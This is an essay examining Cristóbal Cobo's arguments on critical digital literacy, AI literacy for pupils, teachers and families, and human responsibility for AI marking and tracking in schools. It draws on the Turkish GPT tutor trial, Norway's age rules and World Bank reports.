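# Cristóbal Cobo on AI literacy and responsible AI use in schools

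## Cobo's career and earlier work on digital literacy

Cristóbal Cobo is a Chilean researcher who studies how schools use digital technology. Since 2019 he has worked at the World Bank, where he is a senior education specialist focusing on Europe and Central Asia. His recent talks and essays are about artificial intelligence in schools. He argues that pupils should learn to question AI systems and to decide which tasks to give them, and that a person must be responsible for what the systems do. Before chatbots reached classrooms, he made much of the same argument more fully about search engines, phones and social networks.

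According to the World Bank's profile *Cristóbal Cobo*, Cobo was professor and director of communications at the Mexican branch of FLACSO, a Latin American social science institute, from 2005 to 2010. He then spent about five years as an associate researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, and from 2014 to 2019 he was founding director of the Ceibal Foundation's research centre in Uruguay. His doctorate from the Autonomous University of Barcelona is in human-computer interaction according to the Bank, and in communication sciences according to his own author's note. WISE, an education organisation in Qatar, says in its speaker's biography *Dr. Cristóbal Cobo* that he has advised more than twenty governments.

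### Plan Ceibal and the question after access

Cobo's post in Uruguay matters most for his later work. Plan Ceibal, which Uruguay created in 2007, gave every pupil in public education a free computer and connected every public school to the internet, as part of a national effort towards inclusion. Many governments of that decade had "one computer per child" policies and measured progress by the number of devices per pupil or per household. Once every pupil has a computer, that number no longer measures progress, and the question becomes what pupils gain from having one.

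In 2018, while Cobo still ran the centre, Cipagauta Moyano asked him a version of the question in *Entrevista a Juan Cristóbal Cobo Romani. La educación en el mundo digital*, an interview published in the journal *Voces de la educación*. Cobo replied that asking about the impact of technology on learning had done education a lot of harm, because it implies that the device itself produces the effect. He said nobody asks about the impact of the blackboard. He expected no identifiable result from spending on technology if teaching practice, the curriculum and the tests all stayed the same.

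Cobo is right that a laptop is not a medicine with a fixed dose. But a ministry that has bought every child a laptop can still reasonably ask what the children learned because of it, and his reply does not help answer that question.

Cobo told Cipagauta Moyano that "facilitator" was an inadequate word for a teacher, since a facilitator is someone who opens a lift door. In his view, a teacher brings students problems that unsettle what they think they know, asks questions whose answers are not in the books, and helps them learn how to learn, because much of today's content will soon be out of date. He wanted schools to assess how students work as well as what they hand in, and to use portfolios alongside standardised exams. He accepted PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, but complained that schools and employers had so little else to go on. He also worried that technology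 would bring cheap mass instruction for most people while elites kept small classes and the contacts that go with them.

### The argument of *Acepto las Condiciones*

Cobo wrote three books before *Acepto las Condiciones* (2019): *Planeta Web 2.0* (2007) with Hugo Pardo, *Aprendizaje invisible* (2011) with John Moravec, and *La innovación pendiente* (2016). He explained to Cipagauta Moyano that the last title, "the pending innovation", meant that schools had the devices but still needed a change in thinking, above all the ability to work amid complexity and uncertainty. *Acepto las Condiciones*, "I Accept the Terms and Conditions", is much darker. In it, Cobo announces the end of a "digital honeymoon" and asks who gains and loses when a handful of companies run the services everyone uses.

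The argument starts from a fact about people. Choosing well takes effort, and nobody has enough of it for every decision in a day, so people accept whatever option someone has set for them in advance. Cobo takes a phrase for this from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: "choosing not to choose". Each accepted default hands a little autonomy to whoever wrote it, and online that is usually a company with something to sell. Cobo already applied the point to AI in 2019. An AI system can complete a task without the intelligence that a person would need for it. The user is then free of the effort and, for the same reason, more dependent on the tool. (Sunstein is friendlier to defaults than the borrowing suggests, and treats declining to choose as often a sensible use of one's freedom.)

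Cobo describes four ways of offering something free, which the journalist Chris Anderson set out in 2009. A paid product can subsidise a free one, advertisers can pay to reach the audience, one paying subscriber can cover about nineteen who pay nothing, or people can give their work away for reputation and influence. Cobo writes that advertising funds most of the internet, so users exchange their attention and data about where they go, what they buy and whom they talk to for free services. Companies combine these records to predict and steer behaviour.

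Legally, the users have agreed to all this. To show how meaningful that agreement is, Cobo counted the words in the terms of five companies. Google's ran to 2,200, Amazon's to 7,300, Apple's iTunes terms to more than 8,600, and Facebook's and Microsoft's to over 15,000 each. Together they are about half the length of Orwell's *1984*. He also cites an older estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, based on the privacy policies of 75 popular websites, that someone who read the policy of every site they visited would spend the equivalent of 25 full days (24 hours each) a year doing so. Cobo's source for the figure, a magazine article, gives it as 76 working days.

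The companies gain power, which Cobo defines as the capacity to direct or prevent what other people do, now or later. He lists several forms, including surveillance, influence and cognitive overload. Surveillance works best when nobody notices it, and he thinks it has reached that point, since people willingly share their private lives and say they have nothing to hide. Surveillance leads to influence, because a detailed profile of a person shows what will sway them. In the foreword, the philosopher Luciano Floridi describes the best-known case, an experiment made public in 2014. Without telling them, Facebook changed the share of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,000 users saw. Floridi argues that whoever controls which questions people can ask, as a search engine does, also controls the answers.

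Cobo compares the resulting social order to the Middle Ages, when a few scribes could write, somewhat more people could read, and everyone else listened. In his comparison, programmers and platform owners are the new scribes. The rest are "data vassals", including the teenager with thousands of followers who looks like an expert, because using many services for many hours does not show that someone understands them.

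The part about phones and attention has weaker support, and Cobo's term "smartphone zombies", for people who live in the service of their phones, overstates his evidence. He describes an experiment in which almost 800 people did arithmetic and memory exercises with their silenced phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. Those with the phone in another room did best, and those with it on the desk did worst. He also cites Jean Twenge's finding that teenagers who spend more time on screens report being less happy. But he acknowledges that research on heavy phone use and distress in minors shows correlation, not cause, and that scientists had not settled whether internet addiction exists. He also cites a study of about 20,000 parents, from which Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein concluded that family rules and parents exploring the digital world with their children mattered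 much more than any hourly limit.

Cobo proposes better public information and education. Authorities set standards and give guidance so that drivers can find out how much a car pollutes without being engineers, and he wants the same for digital services. The education he proposes is called "critical digital literacy". Schools first taught office software, then how to make and share content, then how to manage an identity online. Cobo would keep all of these and also teach people what happens to their data, how algorithms adjust what they see, and how to judge whether a source is credible. He sees the new digital divide as the gap between people who can do these things and people who cannot. Access still mattered, and he notes that half the world was offline in 2019.

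His word counts, though, are a better argument for public rules than for lessons, because schooling can't give anyone 76 spare working days. Cobo recognizes this, and compares a lone citizen taking on a technology company to David facing Goliath.

### Digital, data and AI literacy

Three kinds of literacy run through this work and the later texts on AI, and they overlap enough to cause confusion.

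- Digital literacy is the ability to find, judge, make and share information with digital tools. In Cobo's critical version it includes asking whose interests a tool serves.
- Data literacy is an understanding of how data about people are collected, interpreted and used, including data about oneself.
- AI literacy means knowing roughly how AI systems work, being able to use them well, and being able to judge their output and decide when not to use them.

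A child could be good at any one of digital literacy, data literacy and AI literacy and poor at the other two. Suppose a class of thirteen-year-olds is writing about pollution in the local river, with a chatbot on the school's tablets. A pupil uses digital literacy to find the town's water report, notice who published it and share it with the group. A pupil uses data literacy to ask whether the chatbot's owner keeps the group's questions, under whose names, and what the company may do with them. When the chatbot offers a nitrate figure, a pupil with AI literacy knows that chatbots can produce convincing numbers that are wrong, checks the figure against the town's report, and decides that the group will write the conclusion without the chatbot.

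### What carried over to the AI texts

Cobo's earlier worry about choosing not to choose has become a worry about delegating to AI. In a talk in Santiago de Compostela in October 2026, he said he wanted children to be able to decide what they let AI do, as Carreira Piñeiro reported in *Formar a profesores, pero también a familias* (2026). He also said that schools put much emphasis on products and little on processes, a view of assessment that has hardly changed since 2018. His essay *Cartografías en borrador* ("Draft Maps", 2025) raises a difficulty with each of ten common claims about AI in education, and again attacks the idea of neutral technology, as the 2019 book did. *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*, a World Bank blog post by Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar, is mainly about the move from access to skills.

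Most of the new material is there because AI can now do students' schoolwork. The 2019 book is about systems that choose what people see, while the AI texts are about systems that can write a student's essay. They therefore discuss authorship, correct answers that hide a lack of understanding, the habit of no longer checking a machine that has worked well so far, and the age at which children should start using AI. Cobo also came to put more weight on the option to refuse technology. In 2019 he thought that giving up search engines and phones was too great a sacrifice for an ordinary person, but by 2025 he insisted that schools must always be able to choose not to use AI.

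The economics have also changed since 2019, when digital services looked free but collected people's data in return. Carreira Piñeiro reports that Cobo, in Santiago, described AI as a monthly bill, like electricity or water, that some families cannot afford. That makes access a problem again, after years in which he had told governments to look past it. Pupils need both access and skill, and a ministry has to fund both from one budget.

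### Who signed what

Cobo wrote *Cartografías en borrador* alone. It appeared in November 2025 in issue 37 of *Ruta Maestra*, a magazine published by Santillana, and is the best guide to his own views.

Journalists at the newspaper *La Voz de Galicia* reported Cobo's statements in Santiago. He gave the main lecture on 2 October 2026 at the first Foro EducaIA, where the consultancy Siena Educación brought together education officials from ten Spanish regions. Carreira Piñeiro's *Andreas Schleicher, de PISA, y Cristóbal Cobo, del Banco Mundial* (2026) had announced the event the week before. Her report of the lecture is a summary with a few direct quotations. Pérez Vilar's interview with Cobo, *Con los niños se podría empezar por hablarles de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), followed on 13 October. In its headline, Cobo suggests that adults could begin by talking to children about AI without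 letting them use it.

Cobo wrote the World Bank texts with others. His co-authors on the post about the skills divide were Rita Almeida, who manages the Bank's education work in Europe and Central Asia, and the consultant Alberto Muñoz-Nájar. Saavedra, Cobo, Helena Rovner and Alex Twinomugisha wrote an earlier post, *Educating for the present and the future*. Ezequiel Molina, Cobo, Jasmine Pineda and Rovner wrote the 2024 report *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Education*, which opened a series on Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Media & Learning's *World Bank publishes report on AI in education*. A report on Bulgaria, *Artificial Intelligence In Bulgarian School Education*, followed in 2025, by Spasova, Muñoz-Nájar, Cobo and Ciro Avitabile.

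These joint texts don't show which sentences Cobo wrote, so a view that appears only in them can be attributed only to the group. Cobo had an even smaller role in a report that Chiran (2026), a consultant, prepared for the Bank. Her acknowledgments include Romanian officials. Cobo and his colleague Alina Sava guided the work but did not write the report.

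## What students and teachers should learn about AI

Cobo bases his case for teaching AI skills in school on a claim about who gains from the technology. He makes that claim with Almeida and Muñoz-Nájar in the World Bank post on the skills divide. The post draws on the Education AI Readiness Assessment, a Bank-led review of how prepared a country's education system is for AI. In this region, the review began with Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye.

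### The skills divide

Cobo and colleagues' core argument is that AI "is not skill-neutral". Pupils who already think critically and use digital tools well get more out of it, while others tend to rely on it and fall behind. Once the tools have reached most schools, who benefits therefore depends more on skill than on access.

Pupils in several countries already have AI tools. In Türkiye, a state-backed assistant gives pupils individual remedial help. Bulgarian pupils can use BgGPT, a large language model trained entirely on Bulgarian, so they no longer need good English to use a chatbot. Romanian pupils revise for the Baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam, with an assistant called SARO, which Cobo and colleagues report raised homework completion by 28%. If two pupils in the same Bulgarian class use the same model on the same kind of tablet and one learns far more, access can't explain the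 difference.

There is less evidence that weaker pupils fall behind. Cobo and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Oakley et al. for the finding that students use AI better if their basic thinking skills are already strong, and that students who rely on it too much may fall behind. Because the study is cited as forthcoming, their readers can't check how Oakley's team measured either effect. A review like the Readiness Assessment can show that digital skills differ between urban and rural pupils, or between rich and poor ones, but it can't show that AI has widened those differences.

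Other sources support this view but don't prove it. Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions, describes a "beginner's dilemma" in which the people who most need AI's help are usually the least able to tell when its output is wrong, poor or misleading. According to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026), most students now use chatbots for schoolwork, and those who use them every day tend to score lower in science. The OECD warned that this does not prove that chatbot use lowers scores. Students who find science hard may ask for help more often.

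In draft conclusions on teachers and AI, the Council of the EU (2026) noted a concern that dependence on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, may gradually undermine critical thinking and other abilities that people need for learning. This complicates the argument because, if the concern is right, a pupil who starts out good at critical thinking could become weak at it by handing enough of the work to a chatbot.

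Cobo and colleagues trace good use of AI to foundational cognitive skills, which children build over years of reading, writing and mathematics. This argument does not settle what schools should teach, but a school that took it seriously might add hours of reading before adding any lessons on chatbots. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, leans towards this approach. Carreira Piñeiro reports that at the Santiago forum he called reading comprehension central and said that someone who has read a thick book is better prepared to read on a screen. In his foreword to PISA 2025, *La IA no sustituye el pensamiento, lo pone a prueba*, Schleicher (2026) also links the loss of deep reading to the need for stronger critical thinking.

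### Skills for students and teachers

Cobo and colleagues think basic digital literacy is no longer enough for students. They add critical thinking, information literacy (finding information and judging how reliable it is) and self-directed learning, which includes noticing what you have not understood and working on it without supervision. Chatbots probably put the most strain on self-directed learning, because a pupil who can't tell that she has not understood a proof has no reason to stop copying it. None of these skills is specific to AI. Teachers have wanted pupils to have them for generations, and a course in writing good prompts would teach very little of them.

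Cobo and colleagues ask more of teachers, for whom operating the tools is only the first hurdle:

- Teachers should design tasks that make pupils think. A chatbot can explain the causes of the French Revolution in seconds. Pupils can't so easily hand over a task in which they compare the chatbot's account with two letters from the period and argue in class about what it left out.
- Teachers should be able to interpret the data that AI systems generate about pupils. A dashboard may show a girl as weak in fractions when she in fact lost time reading the questions in her second language.
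- Teachers should be able to handle data privacy and algorithmic bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of pupils than on others.

The list is longer because Cobo and colleagues see teachers as the people who determine whether AI helps or harms. They expect superficial learning and cheating where teachers are unprepared. A more recent experiment in Türkiye suggests that teachers can also misuse AI in their own work. For the study, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania and several colleagues followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. Sungu thinks that teachers may be using AI to produce homework, lecture notes and lesson plans that they hardly change, rather than to improve what they write themselves. Even teachers who are very good at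 operating a chatbot could do this.

### Four questions about a source

In his essay *Cartografías en borrador*, Cobo argues that flooding people with information is another way of censoring critical thought, so the teacher's work of filtering, ranking and connecting knowledge matters more than ever. He wants classes to ask systematically who is saying something, why and how they say it, and where they got the information.

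Suppose a fourteen-year-old is writing about healthy eating, and a chatbot tells her that research proves breakfast improves exam results.

To find out who says so, she asks the chatbot for a source, since it has no standing of its own on nutrition, and gets the name of a study and a link. Chatbots sometimes invent studies, so she searches for this one separately and finds that it exists. She then asks why they say it. A cereal company paid for the research, which doesn't make the result false but is a reason to look for a second study. Next she looks at how they say it. The chatbot's answer used the words "proves" and "improves", while the researchers wrote only that pupils who ate breakfast tended to have better marks. Those pupils may also have slept more or come from richer homes. She also checks where the information came from. The chatbot's link leads to the company's press release,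 where the word "proves" originated.

She can now write a more modest sentence that is true. But the exercise works only because she already knows that two things can occur together without one causing the other. A classmate who hasn't learned this could ask the same questions and be satisfied with the answers, so the skills divide can appear even in a single homework task.

The questions also don't show whether a pupil has learned anything. If the chatbot solves an equation correctly and shows every step, a pupil can check the answer, find no mistakes and still have learned no algebra. Cobo and colleagues call this an "illusion of learning", in which students produce answers without building understanding.

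### The Turkish school trial

The best evidence for that illusion comes from a randomised trial at a high school in Türkiye. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven took part in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute sessions, they worked on mathematics topics that made up about 15% of the term's curriculum.

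One group practised with only textbooks and class notes. Another had laptops with GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining pupils had GPT Tutor, a similar interface with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and guided pupils with hints, whereas GPT Base would give the answer. Afterwards, all the pupils took a test without AI.

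KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the test, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% worse than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the textbook group.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils whose chatbot had no safeguards tried to use GPT-4, the model behind it, as a "crutch". This is much stronger evidence for the worry about relying on AI than a forthcoming study, and because the researchers assigned the tools at random, it shows that the tools caused the effects. The trial also casts doubt on the Romanian figure for homework completion, which is a measure of practice. In the trial, practice results rose sharply while learning fell or stayed the same.

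The GPT Tutor result is awkward for Cobo's emphasis on literacy, because safeguards built into the software largely removed the harm. The tutor did not give answers, so pupils did not have to resist asking for them. The groups differed in their tools and not in any lessons about AI, so the trial can't show whether lessons would have protected the GPT Base pupils equally well. It shows that design can protect them, and a ministry can probably add a requirement for hints to a contract faster than it can teach children self-restraint. Product design may therefore matter as much as literacy, at least for the tools that schools provide.

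Drawing on a later study, Knowledge at Wharton suggests that AI tools make pupils wait perhaps thirty seconds before they see a hint, or limit how often they can ask in one session, so that they try the problem first. Highly motivated pupils might manage with slightly more freedom. *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, recommends AI tools that teach rather than direct, and comprehensive AI literacy for students, teachers, parents and education leaders.

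Good design has limits. Pupils who used GPT Tutor did no better on the test than those who used the textbook. A school also controls only the tools it hands out. A pupil who tires of hints can open an ordinary chatbot at home, where the only safeguard is the pupil's own judgment.

### Deciding what to let AI do

Cobo spoke about that judgment in Santiago, when he said that education should make children able to decide what they let AI do. His aim goes further than source-checking, since it covers correct answers as well as false ones. It is also harder for a child, because the right decision depends on the purpose of the task. A pupil who is learning to summarise should write the summary herself, but if she is making a poster about volcanoes, she might reasonably let a chatbot summarise a long article. To decide, she has to know what she is supposed to be learning, so her teacher has to tell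 her.

Beginners are badly placed to make such decisions. The GPT Base pupils were teenagers, most probably between fourteen and seventeen, and many still took the answers. Cobo's aim describes what pupils should be able to do by the end of school better than it describes how to get there. He ended his talk with the principle that people have to make mistakes to learn. That is a good reason both to let older pupils delegate badly once or twice and find out on the next test, and to keep younger children away from a tool that prevents all their mistakes.

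Much of this happens outside school, so Cobo called it fundamental to train families as well as teachers in AI literacy. Everyone at the forum agreed, though the officials there disagreed about using screens in class. Cobo's 2019 book had already cited research finding that parents made more difference by exploring the digital world with their children than by setting hourly limits. With AI, a parent might ask a child to explain an answer aloud before handing it in, which requires no technical knowledge.

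The parents who would gain most are difficult to reach. Schleicher told the same forum that parents are less involved than ever and that schools cannot fully make up for families. If evening courses mainly attract parents who already help with homework, they could widen the divide they are meant to narrow.

### Talking about AI before using it

Cobo wants schools to introduce AI in stages. Children would start by talking about AI without using it, the idea in the headline of Pérez Vilar's interview. She writes that he neither demonises AI nor favours strict age limits, and that he thinks introducing it gradually, with training, could produce more critical users.

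Talking about AI before students use it is practical. A teacher can show a class of eight-year-olds a chatbot's answer about their own town, have them find the mistakes, and explain that the chatbot generates likely sentences without firsthand knowledge of the town. Nobody needs an account, and the children don't delegate any tasks to the chatbot or share personal data with it.

In Santiago, Cobo mentioned Norway as an example of graduated use, and only as an example. Carreira Piñeiro's report has Norway holding that children under 12 should never use AI. The actual rule is less absolute, and it also covers slightly older children. According to Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced it in June 2026, after a broad decline in test scores. The version of the story that Ammon News carried gives the details:

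| Stage | Ages | Rule from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First to seventh grade | 6 to 13 | As a general rule, no AI |
| Lower secondary | 14 to 16 | Cautious use under a teacher's supervision |
| Upper secondary | 17 to 19 | Students learn to use AI appropriately, for later study and work |

Støre's reason was that AI increases the risk that young children will skip important steps, when the most important thing is that they learn to read, write and do mathematics.

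Norway used to leave more to local judgment. In *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024), Udir, the national education directorate, told school owners to consider whether offering an AI tool was appropriate, and wanted them to shield the youngest pupils. It described two ways of adapting AI to age: restricting access according to age and maturity, and adapting the technology itself for teaching. This approach seems closer to Cobo's position than the 2026 rule, because it considers maturity as well as age. Other governments have chosen differently. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* notes that Japan has called for special caution with children under 13 since 2023, while the United Arab Emirates is making AI compulsory in school.

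Graduated use without age limits is appealing but hard to manage, because someone has to judge when each child is ready. A teacher with thirty pupils can't easily give the tool to eleven of them and explain to the other parents why. Schools already sort children by age, so a ministry that adopts Cobo's idea will probably end up with something like the Norwegian table, even if it intends to be flexible. But a rule for younger children doesn't protect older ones. In the Turkish trial, a tutor with safeguards protected pupils who were older than the group that Norway tells not to use AI.

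### The case for waiting longer

Catherine L'Ecuyer, a Canadian writer on education, wants to keep AI out of lessons for reasons beyond test scores. Goy (2026), in *Si la máquina sustituye al pensamiento crítico, el alumno se vuelve pasivo*, reports her view that learning requires a person to recognise inwardly that something is true. When a machine supplies "what to think", it takes over this step and the pupil becomes passive, even if she is busy clicking. A pupil who listens to a good explanation may look passive but be thinking hard. L'Ecuyer also argues that education can be personal only if the educator is a person, so an algorithm cannot personalise it.

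She also fears that schools will produce people with "distorted perceptions of their own abilities", as Bartolomé (2026) quotes her in *Nos enfrentamos al peligro de (mal)educar a personas con percepciones distorsionadas*. Bartolomé recalls that she was warning against digital classrooms in 2015. Her fear is understandable given the Turkish trial, where pupils with GPT Base had just got far more problems right than classmates with a textbook, and had every reason to think they knew the topic.

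If L'Ecuyer is right, talking about AI is harmless, but pupils should start using it only once they can think a subject through unaided, which for many subjects is late in their schooling. Brookings' *Um novo caminho para estudantes no mundo da IA* (2026), based on a year-long study, lends some support to caution. It concludes that on the current path the potential risks to students outweigh the benefits, though it is not too late to change course.

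Cobo could accept much of this. In his essay, he describes reflective thinking as inefficient, defends pupils' right to make mistakes, and calls for an "ethics of delay", which includes protecting conversation as the first technology of the classroom. He is as suspicious as L'Ecuyer of algorithmic personalisation, because it uses past patterns to predict what a pupil will learn and may limit her to that prediction. He also insists that a school must remain free to do without AI.

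They disagree about what to do with a technology that pupils already have. If most students use chatbots for schoolwork, they will still use AI for homework when it is kept out of the classroom, and they will have to work out its faults alone if teachers never mention it. The economist Daniel Susskind, quoted in Marin's *La advertencia de un experto de Oxford* (2026), goes further and warns that pupils who are not taught with AI will be left behind. But he also wants schools to strengthen reading, mathematics and critical thinking from the earliest years, so he and L'Ecuyer disagree less about young children than about teenagers.

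Cobo's texts give no good answer on when children should start using AI. His hope that a gradual introduction will produce more critical users is a hypothesis, and he admits in his essay that the field lacks solid long-term studies and rigorous meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. That lack of evidence counts against L'Ecuyer's confidence too. But Cobo also asks schools to prefer decisions they can reverse, and this standard favours her position for young children. A school that keeps chatbots away from its eight-year-olds can introduce them two years later. If it introduces them at eight and the children read less well at ten, it can remove the chatbots, but it will have to find time to reteach reading.

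## Human responsibility and student data

Adults in schools also have to decide what to let AI do, and their decisions often affect someone else. In his Santiago lecture, Cobo warned of the risk of not reviewing what AI tells people or does for them. Carreira Piñeiro reports that Cobo described trusting an automatic system because it works at first as a very human bias. He added that there are different ways of delegating, some decisions matter more than others, and a person must ultimately accept responsibility.

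The bias he described is automation bias, the tendency to stop checking an automatic system once it has worked well a few times. Checking takes effort, and after several correct results another check seems like a waste of time. But a few correct results are weak evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose a marking program gives a badly wrong mark to one essay in twenty. A teacher who carefully checks its first ten marks has about a 60% chance of finding no such errors. If her 30 pupils each write one essay a week over a 36-week school year, the program will get about 54 marks badly wrong.

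More accurate software makes fewer errors, but they are harder to catch. If one result in two hundred were wrong, a teacher who checked ten would find no errors 95% of the time, and would find very few by continuing to check.

### Three decisions of different weight

Carreira Piñeiro's article gives no school examples of decisions that differ in weight. The three below are illustrations, not Cobo's own.

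- **Drafting a worksheet.** A teacher asks a chatbot for ten exercises on fractions. If one has no solution, a pupil will put up his hand and the teacher will cross it out. She can delegate almost all of this and read the sheet once before printing it.
- **Marking an essay.** A program proposes six out of ten. The mark counts towards the term's grade, and a pupil who gets a low mark can't easily tell whether she deserved it. The teacher should read the essay and settle on a mark before she sees the program's, because a number is hard to ignore afterwards.
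- **Assigning a pupil to a track.** A program predicts from past grades that a twelve-year-old belongs in the lower mathematics group. There she learns less algebra, so next year's grades seem to confirm the prediction. Nobody sees how she would have done in the upper group. Her teachers should make this decision themselves, treat the prediction as one piece of evidence at most, and explain their reasons to her parents.

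A mistake about the student's track is serious and may stay hidden for years, unlike a minor mistake on the worksheet, which someone will notice.

How much of a decision to delegate doesn't depend only on its importance, though. *AI Revolution in Education*, a World Bank report on Latin America and the Caribbean (Molina, Cobo and colleagues, 2024), describes central admission systems in Chile, Ecuador and Peru, in which an algorithm allocates pupils to schools according to their preferences, their priority and the places available. During the pandemic, Peru used one to place more than 100,000 pupils who were moving from private to public schools, and 74% of them were still in the public system two years later. Which school a child attends matters far more than an essay mark. But while a school can't undo the year a pupil has spent in the lower mathematics group, officials can publish an allocation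 rule in advance and run it again if a parent complains.

### Control over pupils and teachers

The tracking example resembles Cobo's worry that personalised learning software may limit pupils to what past patterns predict. In *Cartografías en borrador*, he calls this a paradox, because software meant to fit each pupil may become a new form of technocratic prescription.

Cobo offers no study showing that such software held pupils back, and there is evidence that it can help. Molina and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Ecuador with more than 5,000 first-year students in technical and technological higher education. Students given six months' access to ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics tutor, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher in mathematics and were nine percentage points less likely to fail at least one course. That is a good result for remedial teaching, but average scores can't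 show whether the software narrowed what some students later attempted.

Cobo also argues that good design cannot make educational decisions objective. He writes that every algorithm encodes a view of the world, and that data, the means of collecting them and users are not neutral either. For example, if someone chooses to make a program reward a wide vocabulary, it favours children from homes full of books. Audits are still useful because they can reveal that a program gives lower marks to pupils writing in their second language. But an audit can't settle whether that is fair, so people have to debate it.

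Cobo's criticism of automated assessment begins with the point that what schools measure shapes what they teach. Automation may favour whatever is easy to count, and constant feedback from an algorithm can become surveillance that weakens the autonomy of pupils and teachers. A pupil who knows a program scores every sentence as she types will probably write for the score. The report he co-signed a year earlier is much more positive. It lists instant automatic grading among AI's benefits because it saves teachers "countless hours", and that passage does not mention anyone reviewing the grades.

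Cobo's fear of surveillance conflicts with his wish for schools to look at processes as well as products. A teacher can't assess how a pupil worked without seeing some of the work in progress, and the easiest way to see it is to have software record all of it. The portfolios he favoured in 2018 offer a compromise if pupils choose which drafts to show.

Cobo argues that in many places AI may lower teachers' professional standing, make their work less secure and leave them dependent on commercial platforms, rather than free them from routine to become creative mentors, as enthusiasts promise. He says teachers may become passive operators of processes that others have designed. This would also undermine oversight. A teacher who has not marked an essay herself for three years still has the authority to reject the program's mark, but she may be too out of practice to see that it is wrong.

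Cobo worries that when people write with AI, nobody knows who is saying what, or with what intention. He wants them to be open about how they produced the work, including AI's part in it. Disclosure has an advantage over detection software, which can lead schools to accuse honest pupils of cheating, as Molina and colleagues point out. But if a pupil who admits using a chatbot loses marks and a classmate who hides it does not, the class will learn to hide it. Teachers who use AI to write their comments on essays should presumably disclose that too.

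### The ethics of delay

Cobo's general answer to these dangers is his "ethics of delay". He asks schools to stop, observe the effects of what they have introduced and leave room for unproductive time. The algorithm can be used in teaching but should not be used to judge. Decisions should be reversible, suited to their setting and ethically traceable.

The twelve-year-old's case suggests a procedure, though Cobo doesn't propose one himself. Her school could wait half a term, ask two teachers for their own judgment and talk to her before placing her in a group. It would record which data the program used, what it predicted, who made the decision and why, so that her parents could challenge the decision later. It would also set a date to review the placement. She could realistically move back up in January only if someone had taught her the algebra she missed in the autumn.

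Delay can also do harm. Early warning systems use grades, attendance and behaviour to identify pupils who may drop out, and a pupil flagged in October may have left by January. A school should act quickly on a prediction if it plans to respond with a phone call or an offer of help, but slowly if its response would limit the pupil. Cobo's essay doesn't make this distinction.

### A tired teacher with thirty pupils

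Naming a responsible person, as Cobo's principle of responsibility does, determines who receives the complaint but does not make that person check anything. Suppose a teacher needs ten minutes to read and mark an essay, or five hours for a class of thirty. If a program proposes the marks, reading each essay well enough to check its mark takes seven minutes, or three and a half hours in all. Clicking "approve" thirty times takes a few minutes, and by eleven at night she will probably do that instead, though she is still responsible for the marks.

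The teacher may also have had no say in whether to use the program. If the ministry bought it and the head wants the marks by Friday, it is unfair to make her solely responsible. In the 2025 essay, Cobo asked who would take responsibility if a machine assessed someone unjustly or inhumanely. His answer in Santiago was "the person", but it is unclear from Carreira Piñeiro's summary which person he meant. It would be fairer for the teacher to answer for marks that she had the time and authority to change. Officials would answer for the purchase and for her working hours, and the company would answer for faults it knew about.

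Several of Cobo's ideas help her. He expects people to stop checking, so his argument does not depend on teachers staying alert. She can use his distinction between important and minor decisions to choose where to focus her limited attention. If she has seen a pupil's drafts, as he would like, she is more likely to notice a strange mark. A traceable system would show the school that she had approved 1,080 marks in a year without changing one.

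Proper checking takes up most of the hours that the program was supposed to save the teacher, and Cobo doesn't say who should pay for them. The 2024 report contains a more practical example, from Plan Ceibal in Uruguay. In one pilot, AI drafts feedback on assignments by teachers taking a course in computational thinking, and in another it analyses recordings of their lessons. A human mentor reviews the feedback before any teacher receives it, so checking is part of the mentor's job. But mentors get tired too, and Molina and colleagues don't report how often they change the drafts.

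A school could ask for a partial check, in which the teacher marks five of the thirty essays each week, chosen at random, before seeing the program's proposed marks. That takes fifty minutes. If one in twenty of the program's marks is badly wrong, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one such mark within ten weeks. She would then know that the program makes serious mistakes, but most pupils with wrong marks would not be in her sample, so they would need an easy way to appeal.

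A tired teacher may mark less accurately than the program, so her corrections could make the marks worse. This weakens the case for having her check every essay, but a person still needs to be responsible for the marks, because a pupil with a bad mark is owed an explanation by someone who can change it.

### Who controls pupils' data

A log of every mark and approval is also a new store of data about pupils and teachers. Student data governance means the rules on who may collect, see, keep, share and profit from data about pupils. Cobo has published little specifically on this. In his 2019 book, he calls for a new form of data ownership, but for citizens in general. The essay on AI raises surveillance and biased data but doesn't propose who should hold pupils' records, or for how long.

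In the book chapter *Turn Off Your Camera and Turn On Your Privacy* (2022), Cobo and Pablo Rivera Vargas examined how public education institutions in eight South American countries responded, or failed to respond, to Zoom's privacy risks early in the pandemic. They concluded that regulations needed revision and that institutions needed more capacity to implement digital governance. Schools that hurriedly adopt commercial AI products face much the same problem.

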